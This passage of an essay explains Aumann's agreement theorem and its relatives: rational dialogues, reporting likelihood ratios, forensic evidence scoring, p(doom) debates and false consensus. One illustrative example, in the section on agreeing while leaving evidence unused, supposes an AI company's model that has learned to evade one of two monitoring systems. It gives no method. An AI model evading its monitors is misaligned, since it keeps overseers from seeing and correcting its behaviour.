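Hanson and Yudkowsky looked for a referee. Hanson proposed a colleague who specialized in intelligence and economic growth. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson and the colleague had already discussed the question, and said he avoided citing one of his own contacts because he had already influenced the man's opinions. This is a sensible worry, since a referee who merely repeats one side's opinion adds little.

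Yudkowsky then took up Aumann's theorem directly in his post *The Mechanics of Disagreement*. He accepted that a rational person's belief is itself evidence. Suppose you tell an ideal reasoner there is an 80% chance that a fair coin came up heads, and she replies "25%". Your odds of 4:1 have become 1:3, so if her evidence is independent of yours, it must favor tails by 12 to 1.

But this assumes that she took your evidence at face value. She may think you overrate it and count it as only 2:1, in which case her own evidence favors tails by just 6:1. If you are sure that yours really was worth 4:1, you will combine the two to get odds of 4:6 for heads, or 40%. (Yudkowsky's post has 57%, which doesn't follow from his odds.) You are then at 40% and she is at 25%, only because you disagree about how far to trust your judgment.

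Yudkowsky thought that real arguments get stuck because each person can see their own reasoning better than the other can, but also has more of a motive to overrate it, and it isn't clear how to weigh one against the other. He listed the excuses people give for not changing their minds: the other person's arguments are clearly flawed, or the other person clearly hasn't considered theirs, or is clearly overconfident. He noted that creationists use all of these excuses against scientists.

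Hanson objected even to these excuses. Suppose Ben knows that Ann will keep disagreeing with him only when he clearly has one of these faults. If she keeps disagreeing, he should conclude that he has the fault and give way. So Ann can go on disagreeing on these grounds only if Ben doesn't believe she is that careful.

The two men did not converge. They debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, where the audience voted 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky's side beforehand and 33 to 32 for Hanson's afterwards. The debate mainly made more people undecided. In 2013 Hanson wrote that he preferred concepts that economists had already tested on past growth, and that Yudkowsky relied on newly invented ones. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion on LessWrong, puts Hanson's probability of AI doom below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%.

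In their debate, they mostly exchanged arguments rather than probabilities, so it isn't a clean test of the theorems. But small doubts about each other's honesty can't explain a gap of 98 percentage points. Missing information seems unlikely to explain it either, since each had spent years hearing the other's case. By both men's accounts, they differed over how to reason about something that had never happened before, which is roughly the kind of source that Hanson's work on wannabes suggests for such disagreements.

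Aumann's theorem also comes up in discussions of when someone should act on an unusual opinion. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider groups in which any one member can do something that affects everyone. Suppose five AI labs could each release a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one lab releases it. Ideal Bayesians with a common prior who knew each other's opinions would avoid this problem because they would all reach the same judgment. Bostrom and his coauthors don't assume that real groups will meet those conditions, and they also consider remedies such as sharing reasons or deferring to a group decision.

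### How strange a rational conversation can be

Aumann offered a milder explanation of disagreement, that people may ascribe systematic bias to each other. This would explain how both sides can be sincere, but it does little to answer Cowen and Hanson's charge. If Ann has real evidence that Ben is biased, she can show it to him, and he should correct for the bias too. If she has none, she is assuming that she reasons better than he does.

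A stronger reply is Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's theorem that two rational people could have produced almost any finite exchange of probabilities. The only exceptions are exchanges in which one person announces a probability of 0 or 1 and the other doesn't agree at once, because being certain amounts to claiming a proof.

In a conversation that goes 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4, Ann and Ben agree from the start, confirm it, and then both switch to 3/4. An example from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, restated here with another box of tickets, 176 this time, shows that this can be rational. As before, Ann sees only the row, Ben sees only the column, and the claim is that the ticket says "yes".

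| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 yes, 3 no | | 24 no | | |
| Row 2 | | 3 yes | 9 no | | |
| Row 3 | 24 no | 8 yes | | | |
| Row 4 | | | 12 yes | | 36 no |
| Row 5 | | 33 no | 3 no | 12 yes | |

The ticket comes from row 1, column 1.

1. Ann says 1/4. A quarter of the tickets in every row say "yes", so Ben learns nothing.
2. Ben says 1/4. In column 4 he would have said 1, and in column 5 he would have said 0, so both are out.
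3. Ann says 1/4. Row 4 now has only "yes" tickets and row 5 only "no" tickets, so those are out too.
4. Ben says 1/4. Column 2 is down to "yes" tickets and column 3 to "no" tickets, which rules them out.
5. Ann is left with the 12 tickets in row 1, column 1. She says 3/4.
6. Ben can now rule out row 3, where she would have said 0. He says 3/4.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis build the box backward. They begin with the 12 tickets in the corner, on which Ann and Ben would both say 3/4. Then they add 24 "no" tickets to Ben's column, which bring him down to 1/4. Next they add columns that bring Ann down to 1/4 in every row. They continue this way, adding one layer for each announcement. In each layer's new rows or columns, Ann or Ben would have been certain, so an announcement of anything between 0 and 1 rules that layer out. The same method works for any other series of numbers.

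The conversation also passes Hanson's test. After Ben's second "1/4", the only tickets left are the 12 in row 1 of his column and the 24 in row 3. So Ann will say 3/4 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3. The expected value of her next number is 1/4, the same number Ben has just said.

The theorem also covers people who never change their opinions. An expert who already knows everything relevant that the other person knows has no reason to revise an opinion, however much the other person's changes. This can excuse only one of the two people in a standoff.

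Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis therefore showed that nobody can prove two people irrational from the transcript of a conversation alone. But Cowen and Hanson are criticizing what people do regularly, and a conversation can be possible but unlikely. In the box above, only 12 of the 176 tickets, about 7%, lead to the sudden jump to 3/4.

Hanson's result limits the probability of a standoff, whatever is in the box. Suppose Ann has just said 90%. To someone who has heard only the conversation, Ben's possible replies must average 90%, so the chance that he says 10% is at most one in nine. Any higher chance would pull the average below 90%, even if he said 100% the rest of the time. If he does say 10%, the chance that Ann goes back to 90% is also at most one in nine, by the same arithmetic. If they each state their number five times, the stated probability switches between 90% and 10% nine times,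 and the chance of all nine switches is at most one in 387 million.

The earlier standoff between 3/4 and 1/4 was less extreme because the numbers were closer together and changed only four times. Its limit is 1 in 81, and the box of 3,280 tickets comes close, with a probability of about 1 in 91.

A stubborn argument could always have been rational under some circumstances, but if it was long and the two people were far apart, those circumstances are extremely unlikely. It is much more likely that the two people don't meet the assumptions. They may be overestimating their own abilities, as Cowen and Hanson suspect, but two people who are modest about their abilities and started with different priors could produce the same transcript.

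## The case for reporting likelihood ratios

A listener who hears only a posterior can't tell whether the speaker has different evidence or just a different prior. In *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk therefore recommend that people tell each other how strong their evidence is. In their main example, two people with the same prior would still go badly wrong if they took the natural step of averaging their probabilities.

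### Testing a coin

Jane and James want to know whether a coin is fair. Both start out 80% sure that it is, and both know that if it is unfair, it lands heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times privately. Jane ends up 65% sure that the coin is unfair, and James 39%. The average of their probabilities is 52%, but the posterior based on all ten flips is 83%, which is higher than either.

Heads is 1.5 times as likely with the unfair coin as with a fair one (75% against 50%), and tails is half as likely (25% against 50%). So each head multiplies the odds that the coin is unfair by 1.5, and each tail halves them. The odds start at 1:4, and five flips can lead to only six posteriors:

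| Heads in five flips | Likelihood ratio | Posterior that the coin is unfair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 17% |
| 4 | 2.53 | 39% |
| 5 | 7.59 | 65% |

James can infer from Jane's 65% that she got five heads, and she can infer from his 39% that he got four heads and a tail. Multiplying their likelihood ratios gives 7.59 × 2.53, or about 19. That turns the prior odds of 1:4 into about 19:4, or 83%.

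Averaging fails because both of them have moved up from 20%. James's 39% is lower than Jane's 65%, but his flips still favor an unfair coin, so they should make her more confident. Averaging the odds instead of the probabilities shows how much evidence goes missing. The geometric mean of their odds is

1/4 × √(7.59 × 2.53) = 1.1

which is again about 52%. Taking the square root has the same effect as throwing away half of the evidence from their ten flips. (Averaging makes more sense for people who have all seen the same evidence and each misjudge it a little.)

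Salamon and Rayhawk suggest that Jane just report a likelihood ratio of 7.5 in favor of an unfair coin, and that James report one of 2.5. They can then multiply the two numbers in their heads.

### When the listener knows the prior, and when he doesn't

According to Salamon and Rayhawk, sharing likelihood ratios "actually works", unlike sharing posteriors. Their example doesn't quite support this, because Jane and James know that they share a prior. James can therefore recover Jane's likelihood ratio by dividing her posterior odds of 1.9:1 by the prior odds of 1:4, which gives 7.6. If the evidence is conditionally independent, as separate flips are, he can also go straight to the pooled posterior:

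pooled odds = Jane's posterior odds × James's posterior odds ÷ prior odds = 1.9 × 0.63 ÷ 0.25 = 4.8

Both posteriors contain the prior, and the division removes the extra copy. So when the prior is shared and known, a posterior based only on the speaker's own evidence carries the same information as a likelihood ratio, and choosing between them is a matter of convenience. But the example does show that people who hear two posteriors are likely to combine them incorrectly.

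The choice matters more when James doesn't know Jane's prior or how often she flipped the coin. Her 65% could then have come from any of these histories, among others:

| Jane's prior | Her flips | Her posterior | Her likelihood ratio | Where James should go from 39% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 heads | 65% | 7.6 | 83% |
| 50% | 5 heads, 2 tails | 65% | 1.9 | 55% |
| 80% | 5 heads, 4 tails | 65% | 0.47 | 23% |

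In the last column, James keeps his own prior of 20%. If Jane reports her likelihood ratio, he doesn't need to know which history is hers.

Robins (2026), a blogger, ran into this problem in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* when he tried to learn from other people's estimates of AI risk. He first went through a list of arguments and arrived at his own probability of doom, 42.22%. He then looked at a survey in which the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) gave a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. He wanted to take this estimate into account but couldn't assign it a Bayes factor, another name for a likelihood ratio. He settled on a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters, and called the weight largely arbitrary.

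His 17.42% depends heavily on that choice. If he had used the same weights to average the logarithms of the odds, he would have got 4.9%. Neither method accounts for the evidence the superforecasters had seen. Suppose they started at 0.1% and their evidence raised that to 0.88%. That evidence would favor catastrophe by about nine to one, and if it were independent of his own, Robins should have gone up to 87%. If they started at 10% and came down to 0.88%, he should have dropped to about 6%. Their real evidence surely overlaps with his, so neither figure is a serious estimate, but he can't tell from the survey's median even whether to raise or lower his probability.

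Dividing by the prior odds also works only if the speaker hadn't yet heard the listener's posterior. Suppose Jane speaks first and says 65%. James combines this with his own flips and says 83%. If Jane now divides his odds of 4.8:1 by the prior odds of 1:4, she gets a likelihood ratio of 19, and multiplying this by her own odds gives 97%. This counts her five heads twice, since James's 83% already included them. She should instead divide his odds by 1.9:1, the odds he would have reached from her report alone, to get the likelihood ratio of 2.5 from his flips.

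In a posterior dialogue, the listener has to keep track of what each number already includes. This is manageable for two people discussing a coin but much harder in a community where everyone has heard everyone else's number. Robins published two estimates, 17.42% and 42.22%. The first includes the superforecasters' 0.88%, so a reader who has already taken the survey into account should learn from the second instead. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that people should keep asking for the number, but admits that it encourages "misguided attempts at aumann agreement games".

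### Judging Jack

Salamon and Rayhawk claim that likelihood ratios also help people tell weak evidence from contrary evidence. Suppose Ann thinks that their acquaintance Jack is exceptionally trustworthy, and Ben says he is only fairly trustworthy. Ben may know Jack well and have seen his faults. Or he may have met Jack once and been very impressed, but kept his estimate moderate because most people aren't exceptional. Ann should lower her opinion of Jack in the first case and raise it in the second.

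Some numbers make this clearer. Suppose trustworthiness runs on a scale where the average person scores 50, and each meeting with Jack gives a rough impression of his score. Suppose also that a sensible estimate gives the average person's 50 as much weight as three meetings:

estimate = (3 × 50 + sum of impressions) ÷ (3 + number of meetings)

Ann has met Jack three times, with an average impression of 70, so her estimate is 60. Ben's estimate is 55.

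| Ben's meetings with Jack | Ben's average impression | Ben's estimate | Ann's estimate after pooling their impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 55 | 61 |
| 15 | 56 | 55 | 57 |

Ann and Ben share a prior and both know it, yet she can't tell from his estimate of 55 whether to raise or lower her own. The coin was either fair or unfair, so a single probability summed up everything James knew about it. But trustworthiness comes in degrees, and the same estimate can come from many combinations of impressions and experience. Ben would have to tell Ann which score best fits what he has seen and how strongly his evidence favors that score over others. Salamon and Rayhawk suggest she ask him, "Where's the peak of your likelihood function?"

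The same question is worth asking someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 2%. She may have found good reasons to expect AI to be safe, or she may have started from the view that catastrophes are rare and then read one alarming article.

The post also claims that likelihood ratios keep people from counting the prior twice. Salamon and Rayhawk illustrate this with Hanson's suggestion that, if women's abilities vary less than men's, one could predict a woman's later SAT math scores better by moving her score toward the average. They accept that this could improve a single score but point out that it causes errors when someone combines several adjusted scores. Suppose a group's abilities are spread around 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and a test has a standard error of 50. A student who scores 700 should get an estimate of 660. If she scores 700 again, averaging the two adjusted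 scores still gives 660, but the right estimate is 678, because two high scores are less likely to be luck than one.

The error grows with the number of people. Suppose ten forecasters all start with a 1% probability of catastrophe, and each has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each reports 2%, so their average is also 2%. If their evidence is conditionally independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 1,024 and the pooled posterior is 91%. But if their evidence is a single report that all ten have read, the right answer is still 2%. Salamon and Rayhawk warn that people who multiply ratios without checking for independence can talk each other into beliefs that are far too extreme.

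### Whose likelihood ratio?

Forensic scientists have argued about this kind of report for decades. Most experts in forensic statistics think likelihood ratios are the right way to evaluate evidence, according to *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, and organizations including the Royal Statistical Society agree. The usual reason, given in *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”*, is that the prior odds depend on all the other evidence in a case, which is outside the expert's field. A glass expert can judge how well the fragments on a suspect's jacket match a broken window, but she knows nothing about his alibi.

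The difficulty comes when a juror has to use the expert's number. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, object to a formula that they think many forensic scientists encourage, if only by omission:

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × expert's likelihood ratio

They point out that Bayes's rule applies to one person's probabilities at a time. The juror hasn't examined the glass and has only heard what an expert said about it, so she needs her own likelihood ratio for the expert's statement. That ratio is how much more probable the statement is if the glass came from the window than if it didn't. The formula also gives her no guidance if two experts examine the same glass and report different ratios.

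In one of Lund and Iyer's examples, the expert announces that the glass matches. The juror assumes that experts announce matches more often when the glass really is from the window than when it isn't, but has no idea how much more often. If she treats all pairs of rates that fit this assumption as equally likely, her probability of hearing "match" is 2/3 if the glass came from the window and 1/3 if it didn't. So for her the announcement has a likelihood ratio of only 2, however sure the expert sounds.

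Now suppose the juror sees the results of tests with known answers, in which the expert announced a match in 95% of same-source cases and 5% of different-source cases. After 20 tests of each kind, the juror's likelihood ratio for a match would be about 10. After 100 of each, it would be about 16, and with more tests it would approach 95/5, or 19. Lund and Iyer conclude that experts should mainly provide this kind of record, so that listeners can judge for themselves how much weight to give an expert's opinion.

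They also argue that people can disagree about likelihoods without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a machine tosses a coin eight times and gets five heads followed by three tails. One person is certain that the tosses are fair and independent, and gives a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. Another thinks the coin may be biased and says 60%. A third suspects that the machine drifts, so that each result tends to resemble the one before, and says 32.5%. All three have seen the same tosses and applied Bayes's rule correctly.

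Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, replied to an earlier version of this argument by citing a proof by the statistician I. J. Good that, under reasonable assumptions, a measure of the strength of evidence must depend on the likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer accept the proof but note that Good was describing a single judge who weighs evidence with his own probabilities. Other critics called their objection a straw man, arguing that nobody denies that jurors need their own ratios.

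Lund and Iyer seem to me right about the formula in principle, but the point doesn't favor posteriors.

A juror who hears "I am 90% sure" has to do as much interpreting as one who hears a likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer say that a Bayesian listener can use any form of opinion if she knows how the expert performs. The ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's post on disagreement did what they recommend by counting someone's 4:1 evidence as 2:1.

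Jane and James could skip this step because they had agreed beforehand how often each kind of coin lands heads. People who argue about AI have no such agreement. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, by Harms, answers a blogger who counts the friendliness of today's AI models in favor of a 70% chance that ordinary training will prevent catastrophic misalignment. Harms disputes that they are all so friendly, and adds that they mostly look that way because they are still too weak to do real harm. In effect, the blogger thinks friendly models are much more likely if AI is going to turn out well, and Harms thinks they are about equally likely either way. Exchanging likelihood ratios wouldn't settle this, but it would show them where they disagree, which they can't learn from the blogger's overall figure of 2.6%.

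Harms also separates the strength of a piece of evidence from the confidence of the people presenting it. Harms was reviewing a short book for the general public whose authors are nearly certain of disaster, and says their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and failing to find any. According to Harms, a non-expert who finished the book as pessimistic as they are would be making a mistake. The book is only part of their evidence, so its likelihood ratio for a reader should be much smaller than their confidence suggests.

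### Keeping score

Another complaint, raised in the discussion of *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation*, is that nobody can check a likelihood ratio. The post proposes stating the strength of evidence as routinely as people state probabilities. It gives made-up ratios for whether minimum wages are good for low-skilled workers: 1:3 for the theoretical arguments, 1.2:1 for an empirical paper and 5:1 for a survey of economists. Multiplied together, they give 2:1. That would move one person from 50% to 67% and another from 20% to 33%, even though they agree completely about the evidence.

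A commenter asked why the survey should count as 5:1 and not 10:1 or 20:1, and how anyone could calibrate such a number when there is no right answer. The reply was that probabilities are subjective too, and that people can calibrate a likelihood ratio in the same way because it is a function of two probabilities. One objection to this reply was that people can check probabilities against outcomes but have no similar test for likelihood ratios. If a forecaster gives five events a 20% chance each, for example, about one should happen. The post suggests a game in which players give a probability, see some evidence, and then state its likelihood ratio, which implies a new probability. Both probabilities are scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives players their best expected score for honest probabilities.

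The game is flawed because a player can use the ratio to make up for a bad prior. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to events that happen half the time. If the evidence she sees is worthless, its true likelihood ratio is 1, but she will score better by reporting 4, which raises her probability to 50%.

Forensic researchers avoid this by scoring the ratio as if the prior had been 50%. One such measure, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, gives a penalty of log₂(1 + 1/LR) when the claim is true and log₂(1 + LR) when it is false, and weights true and false claims equally overall. Someone who always reports a ratio of 1, meaning that the evidence is worthless, gets a penalty of exactly 1. Jane's ratio of 7.6 would get a penalty of 0.18 if the coin was unfair and 3.1 if it was fair. If she had exaggerated it to 100, the penalty would have been 0.01 if the coin was unfair and 6.7 if it was fair.

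Researchers can also calculate likelihood ratios directly from examiners' test results. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* divides the share of same-source comparisons that receive a given verdict by the share of different-source comparisons that receive it. This ratio doesn't depend on how common matches are among the test cases. In a commentary on two related proposals, Morrison (2025) discusses methods that use such results to convert an examiner's verdict, such as "identification" or "inconclusive", into a likelihood ratio.

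People can score likelihood ratios when they have many cases and know the truth about each. No such set of cases exists for AI catastrophe, so people can't score either likelihood ratios or posteriors for it. They can test both kinds of report on smaller questions, such as how well a safety test predicts whether a model will misbehave after release.

### What a decision needs

Someone who has to act on evidence needs the prior odds as well as the likelihood ratio. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, imagine a search through a database of 100,000 guns, each equally likely to have fired a bullet. An examiner finds a match with a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The prior odds for any one gun are about 1:100,000, so the posterior odds are only 1:10. A court that convicted the gun's owner on the likelihood ratio alone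 would probably convict the wrong person.

A government that knows only that the evidence favors an AI catastrophe by a likelihood ratio of ten to one can't tell how worried to be. The risk is about 1% if the prior was 0.1%, but about 91% if the prior was 50%.

This is a good reason to state a posterior, but not to state it alone. With Bayes's rule, a listener can calculate the prior, the likelihood ratio or the posterior from the other two. "I was at 10%, and this test tripled my odds" takes no longer to say than most explanations of a bare 25%, and it helps both listeners who want to learn from the test and those who want to know how worried the speaker is.

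Some of the disagreement about "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, arises because people want the number for different purposes. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking people who build AI at leading companies for theirs. If the answer is below 1%, the next step is to explain the arguments for worrying. If it is 80%, the conversation can go straight to what someone in that job should be doing. But *In partial defence of p(doom)* considers the number not very useful between two people who both know the arguments and favours discussing how the world might survive instead, which is close to Harms's view.

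Yudkowsky had complained that people who give the same probability of doom may have wildly different models of what will happen, and that most people lack the training to give such a number meaningfully. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* replied that it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. The commenter also thought that the most valuable numbers were mostly probabilities of a bad outcome given particular facts and precautions. Yudkowsky made much the same point when he complained that a useful probability of doom has to depend on what people do.

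Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, goes further. Lohn argues that there is so little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe that policymakers should also consider ways of handling uncertainty that don't require a probability.

Those who do want probabilities will usually need more than one. Suppose two advisers both tell a government that the risk of doom is 20%, and both expect the government to do nothing. One thinks a treaty limiting AI development would reduce the risk to 19%, and the other thinks the treaty would reduce it to 5%. They agree on the probability of doom but may well give opposite advice about the treaty.

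## When people agree but leave evidence unused

Two people can agree on a probability, know that they agree, and still miss an answer they could work out by sharing their evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the coins landed differently. Ann gets heads. Ben's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so she says 50%. She would also have said 50% with tails, and Ben would say 50% with either result, so neither learns anything from the other's announcement, however often they repeat it. If either of them said "heads" or "tails" instead, the other would know the answer.

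In *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) call this a false consensus. It is consistent with Aumann's theorem, which guarantees only that the two posteriors will be equal. They are equal from the start, and this is common knowledge.

Exchanging likelihood ratios doesn't help here either. Ann had a 50% chance of getting heads whether the coins match or differ, so her likelihood ratio is 1, and so is Ben's. If they follow the advice to report the strength of their evidence, each will truthfully report having none.

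The same thing can happen whenever two people each know one of two facts that answer the question only when combined. Suppose an AI company uses one of two monitoring systems. Ann knows which one, and Ben knows which of the two the company's model has learned to evade. If Ann thinks the model is equally likely to have learned to evade either system, and Ben thinks the company is equally likely to be using either, both will say there is a 50% chance that the model can escape monitoring.

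### How rare this is

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis argued that such cases are rare. They showed that "with probability 1" two people in a dialogue reach, in one step, the posterior they would have reached by sharing their evidence.

Suppose Ann and Ben each roll a fair die and want to know whether they rolled the same number. Whatever Ann rolls, there is a one in six chance that Ben rolled it too. They are stuck again, at 1/6 this time. But now suppose that both dice are slightly uneven, and that Ann and Ben know the exact odds:

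| Roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 16.4% | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.7% | 16.8% | 17.0% |

If Ann rolls a 6, she says 17.0%, because that is the chance that Ben also rolled a 6. No other roll would have led her to say 17.0%, so Ben knows what she rolled and correctly says 100% or 0%.

The general argument is similar. Ann will announce the same posterior in two different cells of her partition, C₁ and C₂, only if

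P(H and C₁) / P(C₁) = P(H and C₂) / P(C₂)

If someone picked the prior at random from all the possible ones, the chance of hitting this exact equality would be zero, just as a dart has no chance of landing exactly on a line with no width. So Ann's first announcement will almost always reveal her cell. (Two cells can both give 100%, or both give 0%, without any coincidence, but then Ann already knows the answer.)

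But people don't pick their priors at random. Someone with no reason to favor one possibility over another usually gives them equal probabilities, and those equal probabilities cause the problem with the fair coins and dice.

Even with the uneven dice, Ann's 6 is only weak evidence of a match. It raises the probability from 16.669% to 17.0%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. If Ben also rolled a 6 and they multiplied their likelihood ratios, they would get 17.3%, when the right answer is 100%. Ann's 17.0% helps Ben only because he can use the table to find what she rolled. Any six different numbers would work just as well as a code if both of them knew which roll each number stood for.

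### What rounding and mistakes do

The code fails if Ann and Ben round to whole percentages. Suppose they have both rolled a 6. Ann says 17%, which she would have said if she had rolled anything from 2 to 6. Ben can rule out only a 1, so his probability that she rolled a 6 rises to 17.0/83.6, or 20.3%. He says 20%, which he too would have said with any roll from 2 to 6. Ann makes the same calculation and also says 20%. They now agree and can learn nothing more from each other's percentages, although they rolled the same number.

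Rounding did not stop them from agreeing, which fits the result in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*. But they missed the evidence that the exact numbers would have revealed.

A probability stated as a whole percentage can take 101 values, so announcing one can convey the answers to at most six yes-or-no questions, since seven questions have 128 possible sets of answers. Someone who has studied AI for years knows the answers to far more than six relevant questions, and a range like "10% to 20%" is coarser than a whole percentage.

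A small mistake about the other person's information can be worse than rounding. Suppose Ben has the table slightly wrong and thinks 5 has the 17.0% chance and 6 the 16.8%. They both roll a 6. Ann says 17.0%, so Ben concludes she rolled a 5, and he says 0%. Ann assumes he knows the odds, so she concludes he didn't roll a 6 and says 0% too, which leaves them both certain of something false.

In an example from *Collective intelligence in science* (2026), experts' doubt that their pieces of information complement each other is enough to lower their consensus from certainty to 50%. This happens because the experts don't have commonly known information partitions.

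More discussion can't add information that the participants didn't already have between them. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) proves that when Bayesian agents average their opinions or debate for several rounds, the result is a "garbling" of their combined information, which at best preserves all of it and may lose some.

### Evidence that might be the same evidence

With the coins and dice, the dialogue leaves people with no idea how much they are missing. In the earlier example of Abigail and Benjamin, it does rather well but still can't reach the right answer. Each saw one of two flips of a coin with a 90% bias one way or the other, without knowing whether it was the same flip. Both saw heads, and a dialogue took them from 90% to 94%. This is how that compares with the alternatives:

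| | If they saw the same flip | If they saw different flips |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled posterior | 90% | 98.8% |
| Averaging their posteriors | 90% | 90% |
| Multiplying their likelihood ratios | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Posterior dialogue | 94% | 94% |

Each person has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the two ratios gives 81, which is correct if they saw separate flips but counts the evidence twice if they saw the same flip. When two people in this position both see heads, the coin favors tails about 6% of the time. People who multiply their ratios expect this only 1.2% of the time, so they are wrong roughly five times as often as they think.

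The dialogue avoids this overconfidence. Given that both saw heads, there is a 55% chance that they saw the same flip, which would justify 90%, and a 45% chance that they saw different flips, which would justify 98.8%. The weighted average is 94%, the best estimate anyone could make without knowing whether the flips were the same.

Abigail and Benjamin could easily find out, though, by telling each other which flip they saw. As in the puzzle of the two fair coins, knowing which flip she saw doesn't change Abigail's posterior unless she also knows which one Benjamin saw, so exchanging more posteriors won't reveal it.

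For people discussing AI risk, the equivalent is to name the reports or experiments their probabilities rest on. This takes much less time than explaining their contents. If two people had each raised their estimate after reading about a safety test, they would learn whether they had read about the same one.

### When agreement does use all the evidence

Whether people can trust their agreement depends on how their evidence is related. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a patient who takes several tests for a disease. The results may be independent. One test may be prone to false positives in the same patients as another, so a second positive result adds less evidence than an independent one would. Or two tests may detect different subtypes of the disease and complement each other.

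Kong and Schoenebeck measure what a piece of evidence is worth by how much it reduces uncertainty on average. For a claim with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and zero at 100%. Seeing one flip of Abigail and Benjamin's biased coin takes an observer from 50% to either 90% or 10%, so it is worth 0.53 bits. The value of a second observation depends on what it is:

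| What the two people saw | Value of the first person's evidence | Extra value of the second person's |
|---|---|---|
| Different flips of the biased coin | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits |
| The same flip of the biased coin | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Two fair coins (do they differ?) | 0 bits | 1 bit |

One person's evidence is a substitute for the other's if it is worth less once the other's is known, as with the biased coin, and a complement if it is worth more, as with the two fair coins.

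Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if people's evidence is conditionally independent, there can be no false consensus. Their proof has three steps:

1. Conditionally independent pieces of evidence are never worth more together than the sum of what they are worth separately. Two flips of the biased coin are worth 0.74 bits together, less than twice 0.53.
2. The evidence stays conditionally independent throughout the conversation. Each announcement narrows down only what the speaker might have seen, so it can't create a new connection between Ann's evidence and Ben's.
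3. Suppose the conversation has reached a point where an outsider who had heard all of it would gain at most a hundredth of a bit from seeing Ann's evidence, and at most a hundredth from seeing Ben's. By the first step, the outsider would gain at most two hundredths from seeing both. So Ann and Ben have left almost nothing unused.

The two fair coins fail at the first step, since two pieces of evidence worth nothing separately are worth a whole bit together.

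If the speakers announce exact posteriors, conditional independence also lets them combine all their evidence in one round. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben each moved from 10% to 25% because of separate findings. They would reach their pooled posterior of 50% after one announcement each.

Evidence about AI is rarely conditionally independent, because people in the field read many of the same papers. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, use a condition that allows for overlap. They measure error by the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. In words, their condition is

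error with only Ben's evidence − error with both ≤ error with neither − error with only Ann's evidence

The left side is how much Ann's evidence helps someone who already has Ben's. The right side is how much it helps someone who has neither. So the inequality requires Ann's evidence to help no more when added to Ben's than by itself. If Ann and Ben have both seen the same flip, the left side is zero and the condition holds. For the two fair coins, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is zero, so the condition fails.

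The condition must hold at every stage of any conversation they might have, as well as at the start. In Abigail and Benjamin's case, the inequality holds easily at the start, because her evidence reduces the error by 0.16 for someone who knows nothing and by only about 0.02 for someone who already knows what Benjamin knows. But once both have revealed that they saw heads, they only have left to share which flip each of them saw. Those two facts are complements, and the conversation makes no further progress.

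Where the condition does hold, Frongillo and colleagues prove that people who nearly agree are also near the pooled posterior, whatever form their conversation took. They will also stay near agreement if they keep talking. Aaronson had pointed out that without such a condition, two people can nearly agree for a long time and then suddenly disagree sharply.

However, the guarantee is loose. Ann and Ben would have to agree to within about 0.006 percentage points to be sure that they are typically within 10 points of the pooled posterior. If they typically differ by one point, the bound allows them to be 54 points away from it. Real conversations may do much better than this worst case, but the bound offers little assurance to people who round their probabilities.

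Squared error can also be misleading for rare disasters. Frongillo and colleagues mention two people who put the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻². By squared error they nearly agree, although one thinks the catastrophe 100 million times as likely as the other does. The theorem also holds for KL divergence, a measure by which these two are far apart.

Dialogues can succeed with complements too. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a dangerous model and a failure of the safeguards, and that each has a 50% chance, independently of the other. Ann knows whether the model is dangerous, and Ben knows whether the safeguards will fail. In this case, the model is dangerous and the safeguards will fail. Ann says 50%. She would have said 0% if the model were safe, so Ben now knows that it is dangerous, and he says 100%.

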